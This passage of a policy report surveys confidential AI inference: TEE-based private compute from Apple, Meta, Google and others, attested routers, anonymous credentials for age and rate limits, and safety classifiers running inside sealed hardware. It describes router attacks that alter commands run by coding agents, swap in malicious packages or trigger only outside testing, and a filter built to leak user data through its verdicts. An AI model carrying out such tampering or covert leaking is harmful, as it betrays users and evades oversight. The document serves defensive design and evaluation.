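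Apple promised to publish the software image of every release within 90 days of logging it, along with tools for running a version on a Mac. A harmful release could therefore run for almost three months before an outsider could examine it, although the log entry would remain as evidence. Apple publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so researchers mostly have to study compiled programs. Users also have to trust Apple as both the operator of the servers and the maker of the chips used to verify them.

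### WhatsApp's version

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes a system that runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP confidential virtual machines and on NVIDIA H100 GPUs. WhatsApp uses it for message summaries and writing suggestions. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so the servers can summarize them only if the user's phone sends them, and Meta says it cannot trigger this without the user's action.

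The path resembles Apple's, with an outside relay and anonymous credentials. The app contains AMD's root key, a minimum version for the chip's firmware and the public key of the log run by the internet company Cloudflare. It checks the server's attestation against all three before sending any messages. The log is a simple list, not a Merkle tree (a structure that makes later changes easy to detect), so users depend more on Cloudflare's honesty.

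The log is permanent, so a release with a known flaw stays in it. Meta therefore makes each entry expire, after weeks for the basic system image and after months for a model. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn releases every three hours, and the signature on each list is valid for only 24 hours. An operator who tried to bring back a flawed release would need a recent list that did not mention it.

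Meta gives its programs to "eligible researchers" but keeps its models and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) private. Their hashes are in the log, so Meta can't replace them unnoticed, but outsiders can't examine what they do. This matters for governance because, according to the white paper, some models may classify users' inputs. Meta even hides the amount of traffic to any such classifier from itself, since the amount could reveal the result. Researchers could confirm that the classifier was the logged one, but under these rules they could not find out what it was designed to detect.

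Meta is fairly open about the hardware's limits. The links between H100s are unencrypted, and Meta relies partly on their high speed and the lack of commercial tapping equipment to keep them secure. The security company Trail of Bits has separately audited the system.

### Google's version and the NCC Group review

Google's Private AI Compute extends the AI features of mobile devices such as its Pixel phones. Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine the system. The public summary of that review, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), is also the most useful description of how the system works.

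The models run on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. The servers that receive and route requests run in TEEs on ordinary processors, as do the "AI Safety Modules", which filter the answers for copyrighted material and violations of Google's policies.

A phone using Apple's or WhatsApp's service itself checks the server's measurement. Google's app instead encrypts its data to a public key it already knows. Keystore, a Google system, holds the private key and will use it only for a server with a valid token. Another Google system, Borg Prime, issues that token after checking the server's attestation, so the user relies on Google to check its own servers.

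NCC Group's ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project between April and September 2025, including 15 on the public report. They spent 21 on the overall architecture, 20 on the encrypted connections, and 44 on selected components such as the server that receives requests, the relay that hides users' addresses and the transparency log. The project did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based confidential computing platform.

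They reported eleven findings, three of medium risk and none higher. Two of the three could let an attacker overload the service. The third could let Google use timing to link an anonymous request to the earlier step in which the phone identifies itself, if only one person is using the service at that moment. Google replied that the large number of users makes this hard in practice.

The consultants had to take Google's word for several claims. They could not confirm that only three programs handle readable user data. They also lacked access to the crash-reporting system, so Google crashed the programs during a screen share to show that no copy of the memory was saved. Developers could still see error messages. Google says it removes everything from them except fixed text written by the programmers, so "could not process: [the user's message]" would become "could not process:".

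Anderson and colleagues conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but not against Google "as a whole organization". Borg Prime could issue a false token to an altered server that copied everything it received. Anderson and colleagues consider this kind of risk unavoidable, since the company that builds the chips can always add a hidden way to get data out. Chip makers do have that power, but Google chose to rely on Borg Prime. Apple and Meta show that a phone can check the attestation itself, and in Meta's case another company signs it.

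At the time of the review, Google published hashes of its server programs but not the programs themselves, and auditors needed access to its internal systems to verify anything. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the programs and the attestation. According to the summary, this would help with court orders such as those OpenAI received in the New York Times case. A court could compel Google and the relay's operator to work together to identify a user, but public attestation would probably make any change made to comply detectable.

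### Services that rent out open models

Smaller companies offer private access to open models, whose weights anyone can download. These companies have one less reason for secrecy, and a customer can hash the public weights and compare the result with the hash the service attests to.

Tinfoil is one such service. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes joint work with the Tinfoil community on confidential AI software, all developed openly on GitHub. They also aim to support proprietary models, so the same methods might later serve companies that don't publish their weights. Chutes, a competitor, gives more detail about its hardware. Its *Private AI inference* describes a TEE mode that combines Intel TDX with NVIDIA's confidential computing and admits only signed software images.

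The table compares the four systems as Apple, Meta, Anderson and colleagues and Chutes describe them.

| System | Hardware | What is published | Who can check it | Safety check described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips | Hashes of all releases, software images within 90 days, some source code | Any researcher; the user's device checks each server | None found |
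| WhatsApp Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 | Hashes of all components; programs, but not models or system prompts | Eligible researchers; the user's app checks each connection | Possible classifiers on inputs |
| Google Private AI Compute (November 2025) | Google TPUs, with TEEs on ordinary processors | Hashes of server programs | Google and auditors it admits | Filter on answers |
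| Chutes | Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs | Description of the security design | Customers, through remote attestation | None found |

Apple's service is the easiest for an outsider to inspect. Google's is the hardest, although it has the clearest description of a safety filter.

### Routers that see everything

Many customers never connect directly to the company that runs the model. Software developers in particular often use an API router, a service that gives them access to several companies' models through one account. The router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the model's provider, so it can read the whole conversation. Resellers that work this way can read it too, and even a perfect TEE at the provider wouldn't prevent this.

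*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes four attacks from an earlier study, which had also found real abuse. A router can alter a command in the model's answer, which a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs code) then runs on the developer's computer. It can replace the name of a software package with that of a malicious lookalike. It can make either change only after a certain trigger, so that testers see nothing wrong. It can also quietly collect passwords and keys.

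Xie and colleagues' system, AEGIS, moves the part of the router that handles readable text into a TEE on Amazon's cloud. Logins, billing and the choice of account stay outside. The list of permitted destinations is part of the measured software, so the operator can't redirect a conversation. A small program on the customer's computer checks the attestation before it sends anything. Xie and colleagues criticize existing attested gateways for letting customers check only after the text has left.

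All four attacks succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS, which added about six milliseconds per request. The trusted part is 851 lines long, short enough for a customer to have an AI agent review it. In a small trial, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of the security rules in the code. One ordinary coding agent found eight of them, and another found all ten.

The operator of an AEGIS router can still see message lengths, message timing and token counts. More importantly, AEGIS delivers the conversation to the model's provider in the normal way and relies on the provider to be honest. To protect the whole path, the provider has to run the model in a TEE as well.

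Phala's *Private Inference* describes a service of this kind, an attested gateway that forwards requests to confidential services including Tinfoil and Chutes. The gateway and the machine running the model must each prove what they are. Phala handled 648,000 tokens a day through the router OpenRouter in November 2026, which is tiny for an AI service. When customers use Phala through OpenRouter, their requests also pass through that router before reaching the attested gateway.

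### What the leading AI companies offer

The design guide from Pattern Labs and Anthropic is a plan, not a product. It treats users' ability to audit the software as optional, and acknowledges that users who can't audit it have to trust the model's owner.

Anthropic's more recent offer to businesses instead gives them control over the stored copy of their data. The company's 30-day retention rule also covers business customers who use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In September, Anthropic announced safeguards that keep the retained data in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Automatic monitoring sends warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to look at the data, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). These safeguards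 do not by themselves stop Anthropic's servers from reading a prompt while the model processes it.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, offers a product called Model Vault that gives each customer a separate deployment of its models. Since September 16, 2026, Model Vault has included confidential computing at no extra charge. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the product uses Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP together with NVIDIA GPUs. When each machine starts, Intel's attestation service compares it with an approved configuration. Cohere says that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for every request or only at startup. Cohere plans to open the whole system's source code to auditors. Until then, customers can confirm that the approved software is running but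 have to trust Cohere about what that software does.

On November 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and answers stay encrypted while isolated, attested hardware processes them, and that OpenAI is adding capacity for a wider release. The product is in early (alpha) testing and has no price or general release date. A companion system, Private Safety Processing, checks for misuse without storing customers' data. Tetali had already argued in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk from OpenAI, that attested hardware could serve both privacy and safety.

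Neither Faisal nor 凤凰网 names the chips or reports what code outsiders will be able to inspect. The product's value for governance depends largely on what code they can inspect. If OpenAI publishes only a hash, customers will be able to confirm that they are all using the same program, but not that the program does not keep what they wrote.

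## Controlling access without learning who the user is

Even a service that cannot read its users' chats may know who they are, because it usually asks for an email address or a payment card. If the protected hardware failed, the leaked chats would have names attached. Apple's Private Cloud Compute accepts a single-use credential instead of a login. It does this with a protocol called Privacy Pass, according to *PACT*, a design proposal from Mozilla. Similar methods can show that someone is an adult, a paying customer, a vetted researcher or a person with only one account.

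### Separating the issuer from the service

All of these methods divide the work between two parties. An issuer that knows the person, such as a bank that has seen their ID card or a university that employs them, confirms a fact about them. The service, such as an AI provider, receives proof of that fact but not the person's name.

An issuer can sign a statement such as "the holder is over 18", which the user then shows to the service. But a digital signature is a unique string of bytes, so if the issuer and the service both keep copies, they can compare records and find out who visited. Blind signatures and anonymous credentials prevent this by leaving them no shared string to match.

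They don't hide the user's network address, so the app also needs a relay like Apple's. They also don't protect the identity of a user who includes their own name in a prompt, unless a TEE keeps the provider from reading the prompt.

### Signing a token without seeing it

Suppose an AI company sells a customer the right to ask 1,000 questions. The company wants to answer only questions that somebody has paid for, and the customer doesn't want the company to know which questions are theirs. With a blind signature, the customer's app picks a random number, called a token, and the company signs it without seeing it. This is a bit like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the paper inside.

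In the most widely used version, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All the arithmetic is modulo n, which means keeping only the remainder after division by n. The issuer chooses the numbers so that raising any number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original.

In a toy example, n is 55, e is 3 and d is 27. The app picks the token t = 12 and a random "blinding factor" r = 2.

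| Step | Equation (modulo n) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The app hides the token | b = t × r^e | 12 × 8 = 96, which leaves 41 |
| The issuer signs what it receives | c = b^d | 41^27 leaves 46 |
| The app removes the blinding | s = c ÷ r | 46 ÷ 2 = 23 |
| The service checks the signature | s^e = t | 23^3 = 12,167, which leaves 12 |

The user can remove the blinding because c = (t × r^e)^d = t^d × r. Dividing by r leaves t^d, the issuer's ordinary signature on a token it never saw.

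The issuer's records contain the customer's name with the numbers 41 and 46, while the service later sees 12 and 23. Even if the issuer and the service pool their records, they can't tell that the two pairs belong together. Another customer's token might be 13, with the signature 7. With a blinding factor of 38, that customer's app would also have sent 41 and received 46, so the issuer's record fits both tokens equally well.

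The service keeps a list of spent tokens and accepts each one only once. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) reports that with an n of 2,048 bits, signing a token takes 2.69 milliseconds and checking it takes 0.037 milliseconds. The toy version is easy to cheat because anyone can work out d when n is only 55. Someone could also pick the signature 2, cube it and present 8 as a valid token. Real systems prevent this second attack by hashing the token before signing it.

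A dishonest issuer could still try to identify people. If only one customer bought tokens on a certain morning, the timing of the next question might reveal who asked it. The issuer could also sign each customer's tokens with a different key, which would identify the customer just as a serial number would. To rule this out, the app has to confirm that everyone gets the same key, for instance by looking it up in a transparency log.

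### Proving one fact from a credential

A token carries very little information, but an anonymous credential can certify several facts at once, such as a birth date, a profession and an expiry date. The user can prove one of these facts without revealing the others, and can do so repeatedly without anyone being able to link the proofs. Cloudflare traces the idea to the cryptographer David Chaum in 1985.

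The user does this with a zero-knowledge proof. In Cloudflare's example, the user proves that an account has credit left, and the same method works for age. Suppose the credential certifies that its holder is 30. The app subtracts 18 and writes the result, 12, in binary as 1100. It then proves, without revealing the digits, that each is 0 or 1 and that 8 × the first + 4 × the second + 2 × the third + the fourth equals the certified age minus 18. For a 16-year-old, that sum would have to equal −2, which is impossible because it can't be negative. Four digits cover ages up to 33, and seven would be enough for anybody.

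In the European Union's age-verification app, the issuer works out the user's age and signs only a simpler statement: "over 18". The app then proves in zero knowledge that it has a valid signature from an approved issuer, without showing the signature. The issuer has already left out the birth date, so the proof is used to hide the serial number.

| Method | What the issuer knows | What the service learns | What they can find out together |
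|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signed statement | The person and the signature | The fact, the signature and the issuer | Who the visitor is, if both kept copies |
| Blind-signed token | The person and how many tokens they received | That the token is valid and unused | Nothing more from the token |
| Anonymous credential | The person and the certified facts | The facts the user chooses to prove | Nothing more from the proof |
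| Zero-knowledge proof of "over 18" | The person and their age | That the visitor is over 18 | Nothing more from the proof |

### Limits and bans without names

The simplest way to limit use is to ration tokens. If the issuer gives each person 100 tokens an hour, nobody can ask more than 100 questions an hour, and the service doesn't need to know who is asking. But the issuer has to sign every token separately. At Cloudflare's speeds, 1,000 blind signatures take the issuer 2.7 seconds and use half a megabyte of traffic.

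Per-period tags avoid this. The user's credential contains a secret number k, and for each request the app computes

tag = F(k, service, day, i)

where F is a function that nobody can reverse and i counts the person's requests that day. The app sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that k comes from a valid credential and that i does not exceed the limit. With a limit of three, each person can make three different tags a day. A fourth request would have to repeat a tag, and the service would reject it. Without k the tags look random, so the service cannot tell that three of them came from the same person.

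If the app leaves out the day and the counter, each person has one tag per service. The service can use this tag as an account number, which limits each person to one account. Two services cannot match their users by comparing tags, because each service's name is part of the calculation.

A draft internet standard called Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) takes a similar approach. In Cloudflare's tests, the server needed 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential good for 1,000 requests. Checking each request took 0.74 milliseconds, about 20 times as long as checking a blind signature. That difference matters for a busy website, but it is small compared with the seconds an AI model takes to answer.

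Bans are harder to enforce when users are anonymous. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft for the IETF, which sets many internet standards, acknowledges that anonymous authentication is incompatible with controls that depend on knowing the abuser's identity, such as deny lists. Another draft standard, Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), partly gets around this by giving each credential a hidden balance.

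For example, a user might start with 20 credits. With each question, the app spends 10 and proves that the balance is large enough without revealing it. If the question is harmless, the service refunds the 10 credits in a fresh credential that it can't link to the old one. If a safety filter flags the question, the service refunds nothing, so two flagged questions shut the user out. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens* lists the ability to refuse a refund as one reason for the design. Another is that a user can't make several requests at once with the same credential. ACT takes more computing time per request than ARC, but still only about four milliseconds.

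This suits AI services well. A filter inside a TEE could decide the refund, and the provider could exclude repeat offenders without keeping records on anyone. But the ban lasts only until the person gets a new credential, so the issuer must limit how often it issues them. The service can't ask the issuer to refuse the offender, because it doesn't know who that is. The service could instead give everyone one tag per year and block the offender's tag, but then it could also link everything each person did that year.

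### Tokens, wallets and proofs of personhood in 2026

Privacy Pass is the most established of these systems. Its users include Private Cloud Compute and, according to Mozilla, Apple's Private Relay, Chrome's IP address protection and the search company Kagi. In each case, a few organizations agreed in advance who would issue tokens and who would accept them.

Mozilla began sketching PACT in May 2026 with Cloudflare, the Chrome team and others. It would let any website that knows a user has something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number, vouch for them on other sites. A token from a particular website would show that the user has been there, so PACT would hide which of the trusted issuers vouched for them. The design still needs thorough security analysis. Schlesinger also reports that Cloudflare and Google are exploring ACT as a way to limit how often AI agents make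 requests.

Governments have gone furthest with age checks. The European Commission presented its free, open-source app in April 2026, and seven countries are piloting it, as Reuters (2026) explains in *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work*. Users prove their age to an approved issuer, such as a bank or a post office, and the issuer never learns where they use the proof. The Commission's *Threat Model* recommends that issuers hand out proofs in batches of 30, valid for at most three months. In August, the Commission made zero-knowledge proofs the mandatory method, according to its *EU Age Verification Blueprint*. Phones that can't produce them use ordinary signed proofs instead, and the app shows each of these only once.

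AI companies may soon have to handle such proofs. On September 17 the European Commission proposed a Kids Act that would ban children under 13 from social media. Burt (2026), in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*, reports that the act would extend age checks to AI services, with the EU's digital identity wallet as the long-term tool. EU governments and the European Parliament have yet to approve the act.

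The EU digital identity wallet is a phone app for official documents such as driving licences. Member states were supposed to offer it by December 24, 2026, but a Latvian official told the broadcaster LSM that practically no country would make the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports warnings from digital rights groups that the wallet's safeguards aren't ready and that it could make people easier to track. The cryptography for anonymous age checks exists and has passed several outside reviews, but there is little evidence yet of how it works across a whole population.

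Age proofs don't stop one adult from opening a thousand accounts, or from running a thousand AI agents that pose as people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer give each real person at most one credential, which the person could use at many services under a different pseudonym at each. A 2025 follow-up on making such credentials usable and trustworthy, also titled *Personhood Credentials*, describes using iris patterns to establish that someone is a unique human. PACT tries only to ensure that attackers can't easily get thousands of credentials, not that each credential belongs to a different human. That is enough for rate limits, but not for a strict rule of one account per person.

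### Reading a passport inside a TEE

Zero-knowledge proofs protect people's privacy after they have enrolled, but someone still has to check their passport when they enroll. The European Commission's threat model warns that an issuer might keep the data too long or lose it in a breach, and that images might remain in caches, logs or crash reports. It relies mostly on issuers following the rules to prevent this. The user's phone could check the passport instead, but the user could tamper with the check, and the issuer would have no independent evidence that it had taken place.

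A TEE could solve both problems. The user's app would check the attestation, then encrypt the passport data and a photo for the program inside the TEE. The program would verify the government's signature on the passport chip, compare the faces, check whether the person was over 18, sign a blinded token and discard everything else. The operator would see only a yes or a no. Reviewers could confirm from the program's code that it cannot store the data or send it elsewhere.

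If each person may have only one credential, the program must keep some record of past enrollments. It could store a keyed hash of each passport number, with the key kept inside the TEE, so that a stolen list would identify nobody. But an operator might restore an old copy of the list to let someone enroll twice, so the TEE would also need a way to recognize outdated copies. Someone with two passports could still enroll twice unless the program matched people by something other than their passports.

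A TEE is also useful on the service's side, because a credential only helps if the service asks for it. Australia bans children under 16 from social media but lets the platforms choose how to check ages. Reuters describes a trial in which the platforms asked for no proof from any of 50 test accounts whose owners gave their age as 16. If the access check is part of the attested software, as Gloria Z proposes, an auditor can confirm that the program answers only requests with valid proof, at least on the machines the auditor knows about.

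### Lent, sold and stolen credentials

The Commission accepts that an adult sitting next to a child can always pass an age check for them, but it tries to stop people from doing this at a distance or on a large scale. By default, the app checks that the phone and the browser are near each other, so a child can't pass just by sending a QR code to a stranger.

An adult could also enroll on the child's phone, and the child could then pass checks alone. The Commission foresees that adults might do this for money. Its design limits this because each enrollment covers one phone and lasts at most three months, and issuers must cap how many batches one person can get. Requiring a face scan for every proof would prevent most lending, but the Commission rejected it as too invasive for a yes-or-no question about age. That decision seems right for a chatbot with an age limit.

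Theft of an issuer's signing key would be worse. The thief could produce any number of valid proofs, and the system does not require a way to revoke individual ones. Services would reject the stolen key once the Commission removed the issuer from its list, but in the worst case forged proofs could circulate for three months. The Commission accepts this risk because the proofs protect only a low-stakes decision, and it advises anyone with more at stake to add a way to revoke them.

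### Colluding issuers and people without documents

Apple's Private Access Tokens let websites recognize genuine Apple devices. One party vouches for the device and another issues the tokens, and Mozilla points out that the two could track users if they worked together. The EU's fallback proofs have a similar weakness, because an issuer that secretly kept copies could match them with copies from a website. A court could order both to cooperate. The zero-knowledge version prevents this matching because the website never receives anything that appears in the issuer's records.

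The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes all mandatory age checks and argues that zero-knowledge proofs "simply push the burden of trust down the road". This is partly true, since users still have to trust the issuer and the app. But a bank that already knows its customer learns little more by confirming their age, and the website no longer receives a copy of the passport. Tech Policy Press also calls the proofs an improvement over sharing passport copies, but sees privacy problems beyond data confidentiality.

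EFF also objects that some people cannot get a proof at all, a problem cryptography cannot solve. It asks who the EU app will leave out, given that the app's first option for proving age is a national electronic ID. Accepting many kinds of issuer would help, and PACT would let people without any endorsement use existing methods, such as creating an account.

The drawback of this inclusiveness is that a service that can't see which issuer vouched for a user can't treat a careful issuer differently from a careless one. Mozilla concludes that the service has to base a new user's initial access on the weakest issuer it trusts. This hardly matters for reading a news site, but for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the weakest issuer would determine how safe the whole system was.

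### Vetting people for dangerous capabilities

Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved partners, and its 30-day retention rule applies to those models too. Eligible customers can get a temporary exception from that rule for the more widely available Fable models, but only for internal business applications. Anthropic's safety classifiers and usage policy still apply to these customers.

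An anonymous version of this vetting is technically possible. A biosafety body could approve researchers and give them credentials, and the provider would see only "approved for virology". But anonymous access, while acceptable for age checks, is more dangerous here. Rate limits don't help much if an attacker needs only a few answers. A lent credential could give a dangerous person access, and a ban after the second flagged question may come too late. The anonymity would also be weak if only a dozen laboratories had the credential, because their network traffic or working hours might distinguish them.

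In such cases, hiding the conversation is probably better than hiding the customer's identity. The provider would know which organization was using the model, but a TEE would keep the prompts unreadable to the provider and release only a short safety signal if a filter found something serious. A vaccine company could then use the model without revealing its research, and the provider would still know whom to contact if it received a signal.

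The provider doesn't need the name of every researcher either. A university could give its staff anonymous credentials and keep its own record of who holds them. Each request would carry the researcher's encrypted name and a zero-knowledge proof that the university had certified that name. Only the university could decrypt the name, and it would do so if the provider reported a serious safety signal. This works as long as the university is honest. Independent researchers would need an outside body to hold the decryption key, or two bodies that could decrypt the name only by acting together.

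Whoever holds such a key can identify people who believed they were anonymous, and a court or government could demand that the holder use it for other purposes. Accepting this risk is a reasonable condition for the few people who apply to use a dangerous model, but it would be much harder to justify for everyone who uses a chatbot.

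## Running safety filters where no one can read the conversation

A provider that hides prompts from its own staff still has to stop people from using its model to build weapons or break into computers. The simplest filter that can do this inside a TEE checks each request separately and keeps no data afterwards.

### One request from decryption to erasure

difflabai's *confidential-safety*, an open-source project on GitHub, describes such a filter for companies that run models in TEEs. The project is at an early stage, with three saved sets of changes and no release, but the design covers the whole path:

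1. The TEE decrypts the prompt.
2. Classifiers label the prompt. A fast search for known phrases and one or more language models look for risks such as bioterrorism, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material.
3. A gate compares the results with the thresholds in a policy file and allows or blocks the prompt.
4. If the gate allows it, the model generates an answer.
5. The classifiers label the answer.
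6. A second gate releases the answer, withholds it or removes part of it.
7. The software sends the provider a short verdict and adds an entry to a log inside the TEE.
8. The TEE encrypts the answer for the user. A service that followed Apple's rules would then delete the text.

If any safety component fails, the software blocks the request, so a classifier outage stops the whole service. That is reasonable for a dangerous model but harder to justify for a homework helper.

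Only the decryption code, the classifiers, the gates and the inference engine need the readable text. The rest can stay outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), as in the AEGIS router. Xie and colleagues warn that if the whole application ran inside the TEE, the measured software would be so large and change so often that no user could match it to reviewed source code.

The verdict that leaves the TEE contains an ID, the risk category, the action taken, the policy version and the time. If a classifier runs on another machine, it signs its result with a key held in its own TEE, and the main program checks the signature before relying on the result.

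Chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter can't always wait for the end. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's solution, a classifier that reads the prompt first and then checks the answer every few tokens. It can stop the answer partway, although the user may already have seen the beginning.

A TEE can also protect users when the model runs outside it. *Portcullis* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a gateway built at ByteDance that replaces names, addresses and other personal details with placeholders before an outside model receives the prompt, then restores the original details in the answer. The attestation report includes a fixed list of what the gateway may do, such as "send masked prompt". The gateway does not look for misuse.

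### Proving that the filter ran on a particular answer

The confidential-safety design includes its policy file in the measurement, so an attestation covers the filter's thresholds as well as its code. But a program can be loaded at startup and never run, as Gloria Z warns.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ties the proof to each answer. A program passes everything an AI agent receives and produces through a public filter. The TEE then signs a report containing the program's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. Since the program always applies the filter, a valid report shows that the filter ran on that exchange. In tests, the user's check detected every attempt to change the filter's code, the report or the answer.

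Responses took 25 to 38% longer to generate with a TEE than without one. Each attestation took about 98 milliseconds to create and 5 to check. The protected machine cost 19 cents an hour, against 1 cent for the smallest ordinary machine that would suffice. These figures are a poor guide to the overhead of a filter that shares a GPU with its model, because the test program called its language models over the internet. The design provides the proof but does not keep users' messages private from the agent's developer.

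As a possible future safeguard, Anthropic has mentioned a stricter arrangement in which the model cannot run without a safety classifier's signature. If a bug skipped the filter, the user would then get no answer instead of an unfiltered one.

### How much a safety signal can reveal

Suppose a safety signal consists of one of eight categories and one of four severities, or else "no flag". That makes

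8 × 4 + 1 = 33 possible outcomes.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and n bits can distinguish 2^n possibilities. The signal has 33 possible values, so it carries at most about 5 bits per request (log₂ 33 ≈ 5.04), while a prompt of 1,000 characters takes up about 8,000 bits. A filter that works as intended reveals much less on average, because its output is nearly always "no flag". If it flags one request in a thousand, the average is below 0.02 bits per request.

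A filter designed to leak data could use its outcomes as a code. With 33 possible outcomes, each letter of the alphabet could have its own, so the filter could leak a 16-letter password over 16 requests, or about 630 8-bit characters over 1,000 requests. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, warn that restricted outputs still convey information about the user, possibly more than anyone intended.

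The bound also has to cover everything else that leaves the TEE. If the verdict's ID were a random 128-bit number, it could hide 16 characters of text. Using a counter as the ID would prevent this. The length of the reply can reveal a refusal, and traffic to a second classifier can reveal that the first one flagged the request. Meta hides that kind of traffic from itself, and a service could also send an encrypted message of the same size after every request, flagged or not.

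Even one bit can be sensitive, since it can reveal whether a prompt mentions a particular journalist. A narrow signal makes it impractical to copy conversations out, but users also need limits on what the filter may search for.

Shiina and colleagues' system, CORDE, helps users detect abuse after the fact. Before any data derived from a user's conversation leaves the TEE, the system must record its exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can inspect. In a test with AI agents that often called outside services, this added 0.44% to the time per task. Users might not be able to decode a hidden message, but they would know something was wrong if they had asked only about recipes and the log showed sixteen cyberattack flags.

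### What classifiers cost and how often they err

The first version of Anthropic's filter, published in 2025, increased the computation needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of real requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare a newer implementation of that design with three successors, all aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test prompts | Real requests refused |
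|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

A probe is a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while it generates text. For a model with 27 billion parameters, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. If the filter in the first row of the table uses about as much compute as the 2025 version did, the newest filter adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

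Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this filter and found one serious weakness. None found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

The probe has to run in the same TEE as the model because it uses the model's internal activations. Anyone who replaces the model has to retrain and remeasure the probe.

Google's version, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), uses two thresholds. The probe alone handles the clear cases, and only inputs that score between the thresholds go to a larger model. Google measures false alarms separately for short prompts and for conversations with several turns, including harmless ones that are hard to tell from harmful ones. Measuring these separately seems wise, since a filter with a low average error rate could still refuse most of a toxicologist's questions.

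Filters that anyone can download have done much worse in tests. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three of them on 13 public datasets of harmful requests, attempts to trick AI systems and harmless text. Averaged over the datasets, the filters flagged 6 to 10% of the harmless texts and missed 46 to 59% of the harmful ones. These rates probably overstate the errors on a narrower task, because some datasets contain attacks hidden in documents, which general-purpose filters may not be built to catch. But Jin and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3, a widely used open filter, caught only 54% of unsafe texts.

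The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic tested a specialized filter on its own traffic, but they do show why it matters which filter a provider runs. A TEE can prove that a provider ran a particular filter even if that filter misses half of what it should catch, and Jin and colleagues caution against advertising such a proof as evidence of safety.

### A hundred thousand false alarms a day

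A hypothetical service handles 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its filter detects 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | about 100,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 99.9 million |

Only about one in 1,000 flagged requests is dangerous. The filter is accurate, but harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false flags than true ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the flags to be correct. Anthropic's newest filter, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, would still flag about 50,000 requests a day.

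Test results can hide this problem. In Jin and colleagues' test, 59% of the texts that Llama Guard 3 flagged were unsafe, but their figures imply that more than a fifth of all the test texts were unsafe. If only one text in a million were unsafe, almost every flag would be wrong.

Staff at an ordinary provider can read flagged conversations. At one minute each, reviewing 100,000 flags would take more than 200 people an eight-hour day. In a sealed service, nobody can read the conversations. The provider might see only "biological weapons, severity 3" beside an account number, with no way to tell a virology student from an attacker. If it closed every flagged account, about 1,000 innocent people would lose their accounts for each guilty one.

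The provider can still estimate the filter's false-alarm rate without reading any conversations. Since nearly all requests are harmless, the share of requests it flags is almost exactly the false-alarm rate. Missed attacks are harder to count because the filter doesn't flag them.

Faulkner and colleagues tried to estimate a filter's errors by having a second AI model judge whether each verdict was right. They gave GPT-5.4 ten labeled examples from other datasets, then the text and the filter's decision. In the best versions of this setup, the model judged 79 to 84% of decisions correctly, whereas assuming that the filter is always right would have scored 58 to 69%. When a simpler model received only a scrambled fingerprint of the text, it beat that assumption by at most 3 percentage points. The method helps find large weaknesses, but a judge that is wrong on one decision in six can't pick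 out a few missed attacks among 100 million requests. Hiring testers to attack the filter with their own prompts is a better way to measure missed attacks.

### Acting on a flag that no one can check

The mildest response is to block the request without alerting the provider. If the filter raises a false alarm, the user has one question refused and the provider never learns about it. But an attacker can also keep trying without the provider knowing.

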